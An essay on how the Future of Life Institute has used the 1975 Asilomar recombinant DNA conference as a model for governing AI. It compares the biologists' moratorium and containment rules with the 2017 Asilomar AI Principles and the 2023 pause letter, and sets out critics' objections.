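# How the Future of Life Institute has used the 1975 Asilomar conference as a model for governing AI

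## What biologists did in 1974 and 1975

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit, founded in 2014, that campaigns to steer powerful technologies such as artificial intelligence and biotechnology away from large-scale catastrophe. To argue that people can restrain AI development, it regularly cites a meeting of molecular biologists held in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. FLI held an AI conference there in 2017. In 2023 it called for a six-month pause in training the largest AI systems, and its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) answered the question of whether anyone had done such a thing before: "Look no further than the 1975 Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA."

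### From one experiment to a public warning

Recombinant DNA is DNA made in a laboratory by joining genetic material from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was among the first to make it. He wanted to study how genes work in mammals, and planned to use a monkey virus called SV40 to carry bacterial genes into mammalian cells. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, worked on the reverse, which was to put the virus's DNA into *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, so that the bacteria would copy it as they multiplied.

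SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. Mertz described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and on 28 June 1971 her instructor there, the virologist Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. He feared that bacteria carrying the virus's DNA might settle in someone's gut, spread from person to person and cause cancer. Nobody knew whether this could happen. The several million people who had received early polio vaccine contaminated with SV40 showed no sign of extra cancer, but nobody had yet looked very thoroughly.

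Berg was annoyed at first, but he asked around, and before the end of 1971 he shelved the step that would have put the hybrid DNA into bacteria. His group stopped after joining the two DNAs in a test tube. In an old interview replayed in the Science History Institute's *Science, Interrupted* (2025), he explained that he would have accepted the risk for himself but doubted that he could accept it for the people around him.

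For a while, only specialists discussed the matter. A first meeting at Asilomar, in January 1973, dealt with tumour viruses, and its published proceedings contain nothing on recombinant DNA. Meanwhile the work was getting easier, as Mertz found a way to do Berg's procedure with two enzymes instead of six. Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco, then combined two plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria copy independently of their chromosome, and grew the hybrid in *E. coli*. Boyer described the result at a research conference in New Hampshire in June 1973. Two of his listeners asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards, and on the last morning the participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to form a study committee. In their letter, which *Science* printed that September, Singer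 and Söll conceded that nobody had established any hazard but wrote that the possibility deserved serious study.

### The letter of July 1974

The Academy gave the job to Berg, who gathered a handful of colleagues for one day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. In July, he and ten others published an open letter. They included Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. Another signatory, the biologist David Baltimore (2017), in *Asilomar*, reproduces the wording. The eleven asked scientists throughout the world to join them in voluntarily deferring two types of experiment:

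- **Type 1:** building new self-copying plasmids that might give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where those strains did not already have it. The type also covered new plasmids combining resistance to several clinically useful antibiotics, unless such combinations already existed in nature.
- **Type 2:** linking all or part of the DNA of tumour-causing viruses, or of other animal viruses, to self-copying DNA such as plasmids or the DNA of other viruses.

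They asked colleagues only to weigh carefully a third kind of work, joining animal DNA to plasmids or to bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). All other recombinant DNA work could continue. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of biomedical research, to consider setting up a committee to assess the hazards and write guidelines, and they proposed an international meeting early in 1975.

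People soon called this request a moratorium, a temporary halt, agreed or imposed, to a defined kind of work. The word is not in the letter. The historian Matthew Cobb told the Science History Institute that it came from the debates over atomic weapons. The signatories could not punish anyone who ignored them, and they admitted that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated. Still, compliance seems to have been very good, and Baltimore knows of no violation outside the Soviet Union. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, wrote a 16-page reply pledging to stop type 1 experiments he had already begun. The British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson complained that the signatories might have put things "less pompously".

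### The meeting

The halt lasted a little over seven months. About 150 people met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* gives the fullest account of the meeting and is by Donald Fredrickson (1991), who had issued the rules that followed as NIH director. About 90 participants were American and about 60 came from twelve other countries. Nearly all were molecular biologists, and Berg chose the final list. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, notes that representatives of companies and government agencies also attended. Sixteen journalists were there on condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended.

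Most of the programme was technical, and the participants quarrelled through much of it. On the second day a working group on plasmids presented a strict, detailed classification of experiments. Anderson demanded to know which of its members had ever handled organisms capable of causing an epidemic. Watson, who had signed the July letter, now called for an end to the moratorium without the restrictions the group wanted, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months. The most useful idea of the week was to work with bacteria and viruses so weakened that they would die if they escaped. It came up that afternoon in a session led by Sydney Brenner of Cambridge.

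On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained negligence, strict liability and the powers of workplace-safety regulators to the scientists. According to Fredrickson, this made them more determined to finish the job themselves. The organisers stayed up that night to draft a statement and presented it to the participants the next morning. Brenner forced an early vote on whether work should proceed with appropriate safeguards, and a large majority said yes. Just after the first lunch bell, Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole document. Cohen protested that he could not support wording he had not seen. Four or five people voted against the document, including Cohen, Watson and the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg.

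The organisers kept the agenda narrow. Baltimore lists the alteration of human genes and biological warfare as questions left for the future, and Katja Grace (2015) reports in *The Asilomar Conference* that both were explicitly excluded. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch (2025), says the meeting also left out wider ethical issues and possible abuses of the research, and describes it as focused "on the means, not the ends". Susan Wright, another historian of the period, argues in an email printed in Biosafety Now's *Spineless again* that the organisers had to exclude military, industrial and medical applications because the meeting's purpose was to support an earlier decision that the NIH would develop voluntary controls. Her claim about their motive is contested. The organisers did warn in their final report that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture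 might bring serious problems later.

Some people with a stake in the outcome did not attend. Pollack, whose telephone call had started these events, declined his invitation and suggested Jonathan Beckwith in his place. Beckwith, a Harvard geneticist who had not been on the original list, was a leading member of Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists. He also declined, because he did not want to be the only person there who thought the work should stop altogether. Science for the People sent an open letter instead. Its signatories wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say, and likened the meeting to asking the tobacco industry to limit the manufacture of cigarettes. Participants received copies on the third morning but did not formally discuss the letter. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant who voted against the final statement, later regretted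 the absence of ecologists.

### How the rules worked

The central idea was containment, the use of physical and biological barriers to keep an experimental organism from escaping the laboratory or surviving outside it. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), the organisers' final report, set out four levels of containment. Researchers were to build containment into the design of every experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible. In the table, a "host" is the cell that receives the new DNA, and a "vector" is the plasmid or virus that carries it in.

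| Level | Estimated hazard | Main physical measures | Biological measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Easy to assess, and expected to be minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | None specified |
| Low | New kinds of organism, but no appreciable change in ecological behaviour or in power to cause disease | No pipetting by mouth, access for staff only, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols | Existing vectors, with safer ones to follow |
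| Moderate | A real chance of creating an agent that could cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, safety cabinets for transfers, filtered vacuum lines, low air pressure so that air flows inwards | Hosts and vectors that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Potentially severe disease or ecological disruption | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste | Rigorously tested hosts and vectors whose growth can be confined to the laboratory |

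The required containment level depended mainly on the source of the foreign DNA. Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature needed only minimal containment. DNA from warm-blooded animals, especially primates, required moderate containment because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses dangerous to humans. Three kinds of experiment were too dangerous to do with existing methods: cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture that could make a harmful product. Berg and colleagues acknowledged that the first estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive".

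An NIH advisory committee spent about a year turning this into full guidelines, which Fredrickson issued in June 1976 after a public hearing. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes their separate scales for physical and biological containment. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, an isolated facility of the kind built for the most dangerous germs. On the biological scale, EK1 meant the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, known as K-12, with ordinary vectors. EK2 meant versions crippled so that they would hardly ever survive outside the laboratory, which laboratory tests had to show. EK3 required tests in animals or people to confirm this. Each permitted experiment received both a P number and an EK number, so that one barrier could still work if the other failed.

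In 1971 Berg gave up his plan to grow SV40 DNA in *E. coli*. From July 1974 the experiment fell under type 2, so other biologists were supposed to avoid it too. The Asilomar statement allowed it in moderate-risk facilities if the bacteria and vector had been shown to have limited growth outside the laboratory. Researchers could use ordinary vectors in the same facilities if they first purified a piece of the viral DNA and showed that it did not turn cells cancerous.

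The 1976 guidelines forbade experiments with tumour viruses that the National Cancer Institute rated as moderate risk, but the institute rated SV40 as low risk, so this experiment was allowed. For animal-virus DNA, the guidelines required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. As of January 1977, nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so only P4 with EK2 was available, and very few places had a P4 laboratory. Once researchers had cloned the DNA and shown it to be free of harmful genes, they could move down to P3 with EK2. P3 corresponds roughly to Asilomar's moderate level, so the NIH had made this experiment harder to start than the biologists had proposed.

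### What gave the rules force

The Asilomar statement had no binding force until the day after the meeting ended, when the new NIH committee met for the first time and adopted the provisional text as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The 1976 guidelines explicitly tied the rules to funding. NIH (1976) announced that, from that day, they would govern its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors. A biologist applying for a grant had to estimate the hazards of the work, state the containment and certify that suitable facilities existed, and NIH reviewers checked the applicant's judgement as part of the ordinary scientific review. Each institution had to set up a biohazard committee.

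Other federal agencies soon applied the guidelines to the research they funded. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached the floor of either chamber, according to the NIH official Bernard Talbot in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. No national law therefore required private companies to follow the guidelines. The NIH offered companies a voluntary scheme instead, and by 1983 it had 51 of their safety committees on its register.

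Some local governments did legislate. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month moratorium on P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT while a citizens' board looked into it. The board's members, who included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, knew nothing about recombinant DNA when they started. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few additions, and the council agreed in February 1977.

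Berg and colleagues had intended the rules to start strict and change with the evidence. In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease, which removed much of the original worry. In December 1978 the NIH issued a major revision of its guidelines that lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted the least hazardous classes. It then amended the guidelines about every three months. The 1978 revision also enlarged the advisory committee, once all scientists, to 25 voting members, at least six of them knowledgeable in fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment.

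Baltimore thinks in hindsight that the first guidelines were too strict, since no danger ever materialised. He says they were eased because they "were not law and were judged by scientists". According to Grace, the guidelines were still in force in 2015 but by then placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research.

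## The 2017 conference at Asilomar and its 23 AI principles

In January 2017 FLI brought AI researchers, company executives, economists, lawyers and philosophers to Beneficial AI 2017, a conference at the same centre where the biologists had met 42 years earlier. The conference's main product was the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 voluntary statements about how people should develop and use AI.

FLI's main written accounts of the 2017 conference do not compare it with the 1975 one, despite the shared name. Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, gives the programme and guest list. *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) describes the drafting of the principles, and *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) announces the results. None of the three, in its current online version, mentions the 1975 biologists or explains the choice of venue.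 FLI's president, Max Tegmark (2017), describes the conference at length in the epilogue of *Life 3.0*, which he began writing on the flight home, but he does not explain the venue either. Journalists did make the connection. GeekWire noted the shared location in its report on the principles. Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* (2023) says the organisers chose the place deliberately, but gives no source.

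### Two forerunners

Better evidence comes from an earlier AI meeting at Asilomar. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. He chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. The panel's tasks, listed in AAAI's *Report from the Panel Chairs*, included considering whether guidelines for AI research would be worth having. After months of email and telephone calls, 19 people met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009, according to AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*.

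Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, said they chose Asilomar mainly because it was a fabulous place to sit and reflect, but also for "the broad symbolism of the location". They hoped to write something as crisp and readable as the biologists' report. "However, the symbolism stops there", they added. The biologists had faced sudden advances and had a moratorium in force, whereas AI was advancing gradually, and some AI researchers found the pace disappointing. The panel doubted that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and suggested explaining to the public why such outcomes were unlikely. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traces Stanford University's century-long programme of reports on AI back to this panel.

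Horvitz and Selman sat on the seven-member scientific committee that organised the 2017 conference, and at least seven of the 19 people from 2009, including Selman, came back for it. Someone on that committee probably had 1975 in mind.

Selman's undated slides on FLI's website, *Intelligence Explosion*, describe the 2009 meeting as "modeled after" the one in 1975. Five years after the panel, he wrote, many AI researchers had changed their minds about urgency, mostly because machines were beginning to see and hear. But he saw no agreement on what to do. He also considered where the comparison with 1975 fails. Recombinant DNA experiments had posed immediate risks, which physical containment largely addressed. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but they would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, such as face recognition, which already existed,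 or the autonomy that self-driving cars need. He thought building safeguards into the systems themselves was more promising.

The other forerunner was the 2015 case study by Katja Grace, who later attended the 2017 conference. She wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on AI safety. Grace wanted to know whether people had ever succeeded at something with the features that made AI safety work look unpromising. She examined six such features: the risk is novel, few eminent scientists worry about it, the prediction is complicated, the remedy is useful only against that risk, there is little chance to learn from mistakes, and people act at least fifteen years ahead of the danger.

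Asilomar 1975 matched AI risk fairly well on novelty, complexity and the difficulty of learning by trial and error, but differed in two respects. Many eminent biologists led the effort, whereas AI researchers seldom led work on AI risk in 2015. The biologists also dealt with experiments they could already do, and Grace found hardly any sign that they had tried to prevent dangers more than fifteen years away.

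Grace's verdict on the 1975 meeting is mixed. Scientists and companies kept to limits that nobody could force on them, but the precautions were never really tested because the feared dangers hardly existed. She doubts that the precautions would have been enough against an extreme danger. Suppose that organisms escape about once a month and better procedures halve the chance of an outbreak. The procedures would halve the harm from an organism that causes a brief stomach ache, but if the organism could destroy civilisation, they would delay the disaster by only about a month. Grace also found that scientists tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's risky. The astronomer Martin Rees, who spoke at the 2017 conference, suspected that such a voluntary consensus would be harder to reach today because fields are larger and competition and commercial pressure are stronger.

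### How FLI drafted the principles

FLI started from what other people had written. By the end of 2016 the US government, Stanford, the engineers' association IEEE and an industry group called the Partnership on AI had all published recommendations or tenets. Tegmark gives the fullest account of what happened next:

1. Lucas Perry of FLI read every such document that the team had found and extracted the opinions in it.
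2. The team grouped similar opinions, cut surplus wording and added influential views that people had expressed only in talks or informally. This produced a single list.
3. A month before the conference, the organisers sent the list to the participants, asked for improvements and new principles, and revised it heavily.
4. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles that interested them most. They refined some, added others and in several cases wrote competing versions of the same one.
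5. The organisers then surveyed all the participants on each version of each principle, and kept only those that at least 90% supported.

Some principles received more than 97% support. The threshold eliminated several popular ones at the last minute, including some of Tegmark's favourites, but most participants were willing to sign the remaining list as a whole, and did so on a sheet that went round the auditorium.

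This procedure was more careful than the one in 1975, when the organisers wrote through the night and took a show of hands on a text that some participants had not seen. The task was also harder. The biologists nearly all came from one discipline, while Patrick Lin, an ethicist at California Polytechnic State University who attended in 2017, called the drafting an exercise for a field with "no cohesive identity" (quoted in Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*). But a 90% rule favours statements that almost nobody objects to, whereas the biologists approved a document that restricted their own experiments, over the objections of two of the most famous people in the room.

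About 160 people took part in the AI conference. FLI's caption to the group photograph and its list of people missing from the photograph total 157 names. The participants included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Larry Page of Google, Elon Musk, and Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI. Most members of the scientific committee were academics, but Horvitz worked for Microsoft, Peter Norvig for Google, and Francesca Rossi for both IBM and the University of Padua. Conn lists the sponsors as Musk, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Alexander Tamas, the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, and the Open Philanthropy Project, a Californian charity. Musk had already given $10 million for the AI safety grants that FLI announced in 2015, and the grant winners presented their work at a workshop just before the conference.

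The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, England, whose three founders all spoke at the conference, reported that the principles had more than 1,500 signatures by 31 January (CSER, 2017). According to *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), several thousand AI researchers eventually signed, and other groups published over a dozen further sets of principles.

### What the principles ask for

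Principle 20, on importance, states that advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth and that people should manage it "with commensurate care and resources". FLI quoted it six years later in its letter calling for a pause. Principle 5, on avoiding races, states that teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards", out of concern that laboratories competing to finish first will skimp on safety. The principle depends on such standards existing but does not set any.

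Under Principle 19, on capability caution, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities" because experts disagree about them. Even some people who signed the principles disagreed with this one. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told FLI that as a scientist he naturally agreed, but he was bothered by the implication that superhuman AI might arrive very soon. He thought this distracted from job losses and from terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville defended the principle by analogy with cryptography, where researchers routinely assume the worst case. He argued that if AI turns out less capable than researchers feared, the preparation will have done no harm.

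Tegmark admits that some of the principles sound uncontroversial, but he maintains that many have "real teeth" and proposes testing this by negating them. Anyone who declares that superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks) is impossible violates principle 19. Anyone who calls research on existential risk from AI a total waste violates principle 21, which demands planning for catastrophic risks in proportion to their expected impact. The test does show that these principles have content, and plenty of people would have rejected them in 2017. But both of his examples are opinions, and a laboratory could hold opinions that comply with the principles and still train exactly the same systems.

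Principle 22, on recursive self-improvement, comes closest to a rule about research. It requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems that improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number.

Under the 1975 statement, a biologist who wanted to put monkey DNA into *E. coli* needed at least moderate containment, which meant a fixed list of equipment, from gloves to filtered vacuum lines, and a bacterium that would multiply poorly if it escaped. She or anyone else could check her laboratory against the list. In 2017, principle 22 called for strict measures for self-improving systems, but a programmer who wanted to build one had to decide for herself how fast an improvement counted as rapid, which measures were strict enough and when to stop.

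In fairness to FLI, nobody in 2017 had such a system to write rules for, while the biologists could borrow from existing practice with dangerous germs. But ignorance is only part of the explanation, because the biologists also didn't know how dangerous their experiments were. They still assigned the experiments to containment levels, expecting to correct the levels later.

The 2017 conference called for no moratorium, even on self-improving systems, and nobody undertook to enforce the principles. In 1975 the NIH, which could withhold grants, took up the biologists' text the day after the meeting. FLI had only signatures to back its principles, which it described in its newsletter as "aspirational goals". Tegmark hoped they would be a starting point for more detailed discussions leading to sensible policies.

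### The charge that experts set the agenda

*Getting democracy wrong* is the most sustained attack on FLI's use of Asilomar. Blue and Hogan (2024), two Canadian academics, criticise what they call the Asilomar model, in which scientists and developers themselves identify a technology's risks and draft the first rules. They argue that the 2017 process shut out the public, strengthened industry's control over how AI is governed, and promoted longtermism, by which they mean a movement that gives priority to protecting people in the distant future from catastrophe.

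Their first charge is that talk of existential risk diverts attention from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and surveillance. Tegmark openly acknowledges part of this. He wanted to make AI safety research mainstream, and he was delighted that superintelligence and existential risk had become respectable topics. He thinks participants at FLI's first AI conference, in Puerto Rico two years earlier, could never have adopted such principles. So FLI set out to change the agenda, and it succeeded.

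The agenda was broader than Blue and Hogan suggest. Only five of the 23 principles fall under longer-term issues. Others deal with privacy, shared prosperity, autonomous weapons and the use of AI by courts. The first day was largely about economics and the last morning about law, policy and ethics. Blue and Hogan write that much of the conference concerned "ways to circumvent regulation", but the session descriptions they quote do not support this. One describes a session on how to update legal systems and international treaties to keep pace with AI.

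Their charge of a closed process contains two factual mistakes. They give the attendance as more than 1,000, about six times the number on FLI's list, perhaps because they confused participants with signatories, who Tegmark says included more than a thousand AI researchers. They also name Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI industry, among the scholars conspicuously absent, but FLI's photograph caption places her in the front row. Kate Crawford, another well-known critic, spoke on the law panel, and the policy panel included two people from outside industry, Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch.

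Correcting the attendance figure helps their argument, because it means a much smaller group wrote the principles. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose whom to invite, and Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019) also observed in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* that the participants seemed to come mainly from academia and industry. FLI posted most of the talks and opened moderated comment pages, listed in its *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*, only after the text was finished.

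Bill Hibbard attended the Puerto Rico conference but was not invited to Asilomar. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) refused to sign the principles because they require explanations only when AI causes harm or takes part in judicial decisions. He wanted developers to disclose the purpose and workings of every advanced system. Otherwise, he argued, the public would have to trust "technology elites" to interpret vague principles reasonably. It is unknown whether 90% of the participants would have agreed with him.

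In a statement quoted by Blue and Hogan, FLI defends expert meetings by saying they "can significantly improve common understanding and improve our collective future". In *Francesca Rossi Interview* (Conn, 2017), Rossi praised the mix of disciplines at the 2017 conference. FLI barred journalists from the Puerto Rico conference because Tegmark thought that news coverage magnified disagreements and made it harder for people with different views to talk. These are good reasons to hold discussions in private, but weaker reasons to settle the wording of principles meant for everyone before anyone else could comment. The biologists in 1975 had also managed to hold their discussions with 16 journalists in the room.

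The criticism about industry is the strongest. Senior people from the companies building AI helped choose the principles that would apply to them, and one of them also paid for the conference. Berg had warned against this in 2008, arguing that publicly funded scientists should ally themselves with the public early, because once company scientists dominated a field "it will simply be too late". In 2000, many of the 1975 organisers returned to Asilomar with ethicists, lawyers and historians to discuss whether their approach still suited new technologies. According to Blue and Hogan, the participants concluded that it did not, partly because commercial interests had undermined the case for scientists governing themselves.

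Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science at Arizona State University, has an objection that would apply even without the companies. In *Limits of Responsibility* (2015), he discussed biologists and ethicists who called for a moratorium on heritable changes to human DNA after a retreat in California. As Blue and Hogan summarise his argument, scientists who follow the Asilomar model decide what the problem is, and the public can only react to their answer. He thinks a democracy should first work out together what it wants from a technology. In *Taking responsibility* (2025), he adds that self-regulation may keep the public quiet for a while but has eventually produced "reactive distrust".

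The events of the 1970s fit the first part of his argument fairly well. Even the citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which had real power over the research, mostly endorsed guidelines that biologists had framed around laboratory safety. His claim about distrust is harder to assess. Grace reports that Berg believed scientists' openness in 1975 had won them a good deal of public trust. People came to distrust genetically modified food in the 1990s, but their commercial and ethical objections might have arisen whatever the biologists had done at Asilomar.

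The participants in 2017 had less power over the public than the biologists had in 1975, because no regulator was waiting to turn their principles into rules, but they still chose which question to address. Under Principle 23, superintelligence should serve "widely shared ethical ideals" and benefit everyone rather than one country or organisation. Under Principle 16, humans should choose whether to delegate decisions to AI. None of the 23 principles addresses whether the public wants anyone to build superintelligence at all, or how it could refuse.

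## The 2023 letter calling for a pause on training large AI systems

On 22 March 2023 FLI published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the most capable language model on the market, eight days earlier. The letter starts from the 2017 principle that people should manage advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources". FLI complained that nobody was doing so, and that laboratories had instead entered an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their makers could not understand or reliably control.

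### Where biology comes in

Near the end of the letter, FLI wrote, "Society has hit pause on other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects on society." Footnote 5 lists four examples: human cloning, human germline modification (changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos in ways descendants inherit), gain-of-function research and eugenics. The footnote does not list recombinant DNA.

FLI brought up the 1975 meeting nine days later, in its FAQ of 31 March. Its newsletter of the same day, *Pause Giant AI Experiments!* (Akhil, 2023), linked to the 2017 principles, but its historical example was from 1945, when physicists on the Manhattan Project urged the United States not to use atomic bombs to force Japan's surrender. The government used them anyway. Akhil asked readers how likely AI laboratories were to stop, given the commercial and geopolitical pressure on them.

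Cloning and germline editing became central to Tegmark's later arguments. The other two examples in the footnote differ greatly in quality. Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other organism new abilities, such as spreading more easily, often to learn how dangerous it might become in nature. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new experiments of this kind on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It lifted the halt in December 2017, once it had a procedure for reviewing proposals. This was a real pause, and officials enforced it by withholding money, as the NIH could in the 1970s. The pause did not settle the argument over the research. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, counts these disputes among the most bitter in biotechnology.

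Eugenics is a poor example of a pause. Governments used forced sterilisation and other means to control who had children. They gave this up over decades, after doing enormous harm, and nobody proposed resuming it once safety rules were in place. The rejection may also be incomplete, since Cobb regards choosing embryos for supposedly better characteristics as a form of eugenics.

### The FAQ's version of 1975

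In the FAQ, the Future of Life Institute wrote that scientists had halted recombinant DNA experiments "in the 60's and 70's" because of potential hazards. The general halt lasted only from July 1974 to February 1975 and covered just two types of experiment. Nobody had made recombinant DNA in the 1960s, but the Institute may have been thinking of the working viral DNA and RNA that biochemists had by then made in test tubes. *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, from the National Library of Medicine, says this work already worried people.

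FLI also credited "leading scientists and government experts" with prohibiting some experiments and designing rules for the rest. Officials attended, but molecular biologists ran the meeting and wrote its statement. The FAQ leaves out the government's most important contribution, the NIH's power over funding. According to the National Library of Medicine, the NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects. No public body had similar power over AI companies in 2023.

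FLI's third claim is that stepping back can build trust and "subsequently accelerate progress". Most accounts agree that the halt did little lasting damage. The National Library of Medicine concludes that it slowed research briefly and that common rules then helped the work proceed safely. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on AI policy, cites the 1975 conference to argue that high-risk research can proceed under careful controls "without sacrificing scientific progress", and notes that decades of work followed without a documented public health incident.

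This evidence shows that biotechnology flourished after a short halt, but not that the halt was the cause. The best argument that the halt sped up the field is that it may have spared biologists worse restrictions. Alex Capron, who attended in 1975, recalls in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that the legal experts warned that less sympathetic outsiders would step in if the scientists did not take the lead. But Baltimore thinks the first rules were too strict, and Berg feared for a time that the furore would stop biologists from investigating human genetics, according to a profile in Distillations magazine. The safety record is also weak evidence, because the laboratory bacteria turned out to be harmless.

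### The letters of 1974 and 2023

FLI's letter is more like the biologists' letter of July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), than like the Asilomar meeting, because the 1974 letter contained the request to stop.

| | July 1974 | March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed | Eleven scientists on a National Academy of Sciences committee | Tens of thousands of people, mostly outside the companies concerned |
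| Who had to stop | The signatories and every other scientist in the field | All AI laboratories, in practice a handful of companies |
| What they had to stop | Two described types of experiment | Training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" |
| For how long | No fixed period | At least six months |
| What would end the halt | Better evaluation of the hazards, or adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading | No stated condition apart from the minimum period |
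| What if people refused | No provision | Governments should impose a moratorium |
| Who complied | Almost everyone, as far as anyone knows | No laboratory announced a halt in response |

The signatories of the 1974 letter asked for a sacrifice that they would share. Boyer and Cohen had just shown that the technique worked, and Berg and the other signatories accepted that they might have to abandon worthwhile experiments. In 2023 FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting the heads of several nonprofits and AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Everyone else first heard of it when FLI asked them to sign. Most of the people on FLI's list of the most prominent signatories would have given up nothing in a pause. The list includes three DeepMind researchers and the head of Stability AI, a smaller company, but nobody from OpenAI.

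The number of signatures is uncertain. FLI listed 27,565 on 5 May 2023, while other counts from that spring exceed 50,000. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that pranksters had added false names, including those of Yann LeCun and the Chinese president Xi Jinping. FLI then tightened its checks.

A biologist in 1974 could tell from the two descriptions whether her next experiment fell under them, but it was harder for a company in 2023 to tell whether the pause covered its next system. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. In the FAQ, FLI suggested measuring power by the total computation used in training and setting a threshold, but it gave no figure. OpenAI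 had kept the details of GPT-4's training secret, so its rivals could not work out the figure themselves.

The biologists also planned how their halt would end, with a committee to study the hazards and a meeting early the next year. FLI asked for a pause of at least six months, during which laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That is a much higher standard than the biologists set in 1975, when they accepted some risk and matched the containment to it. FLI conceded in the FAQ that its wider programme would take longer than six months, but did not explain there or in the letter whether training could restart after six months if the protocols were unfinished.

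### What the signatories expected

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), a paper written for a course at MIT, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec asked early signatories why they had signed the letter. They sent 143 emails to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly all the early signatories connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories.

Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. A large majority did not share the apocalyptic fears expressed in it and worried more about misinformation, fraud, job losses and companies releasing products they did not understand.

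The signatories of the letter wanted to get attention. Some wanted to give developers an excuse to be careful. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter offered companies "some cover" and believed they had slowed down a little. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to influence governments because he thought regulators might change something but a thousand signatures would not.

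The sample is small and self-selected, as Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge, and three quarters of the emails produced no contribution. It still shows a large difference from 1974, when the eleven biologists meant their request literally and followed it themselves. Many of FLI's early supporters treated the pause as a way to start a public argument. They succeeded in that, but they had also predicted that companies would ignore the request.

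### A commercial field

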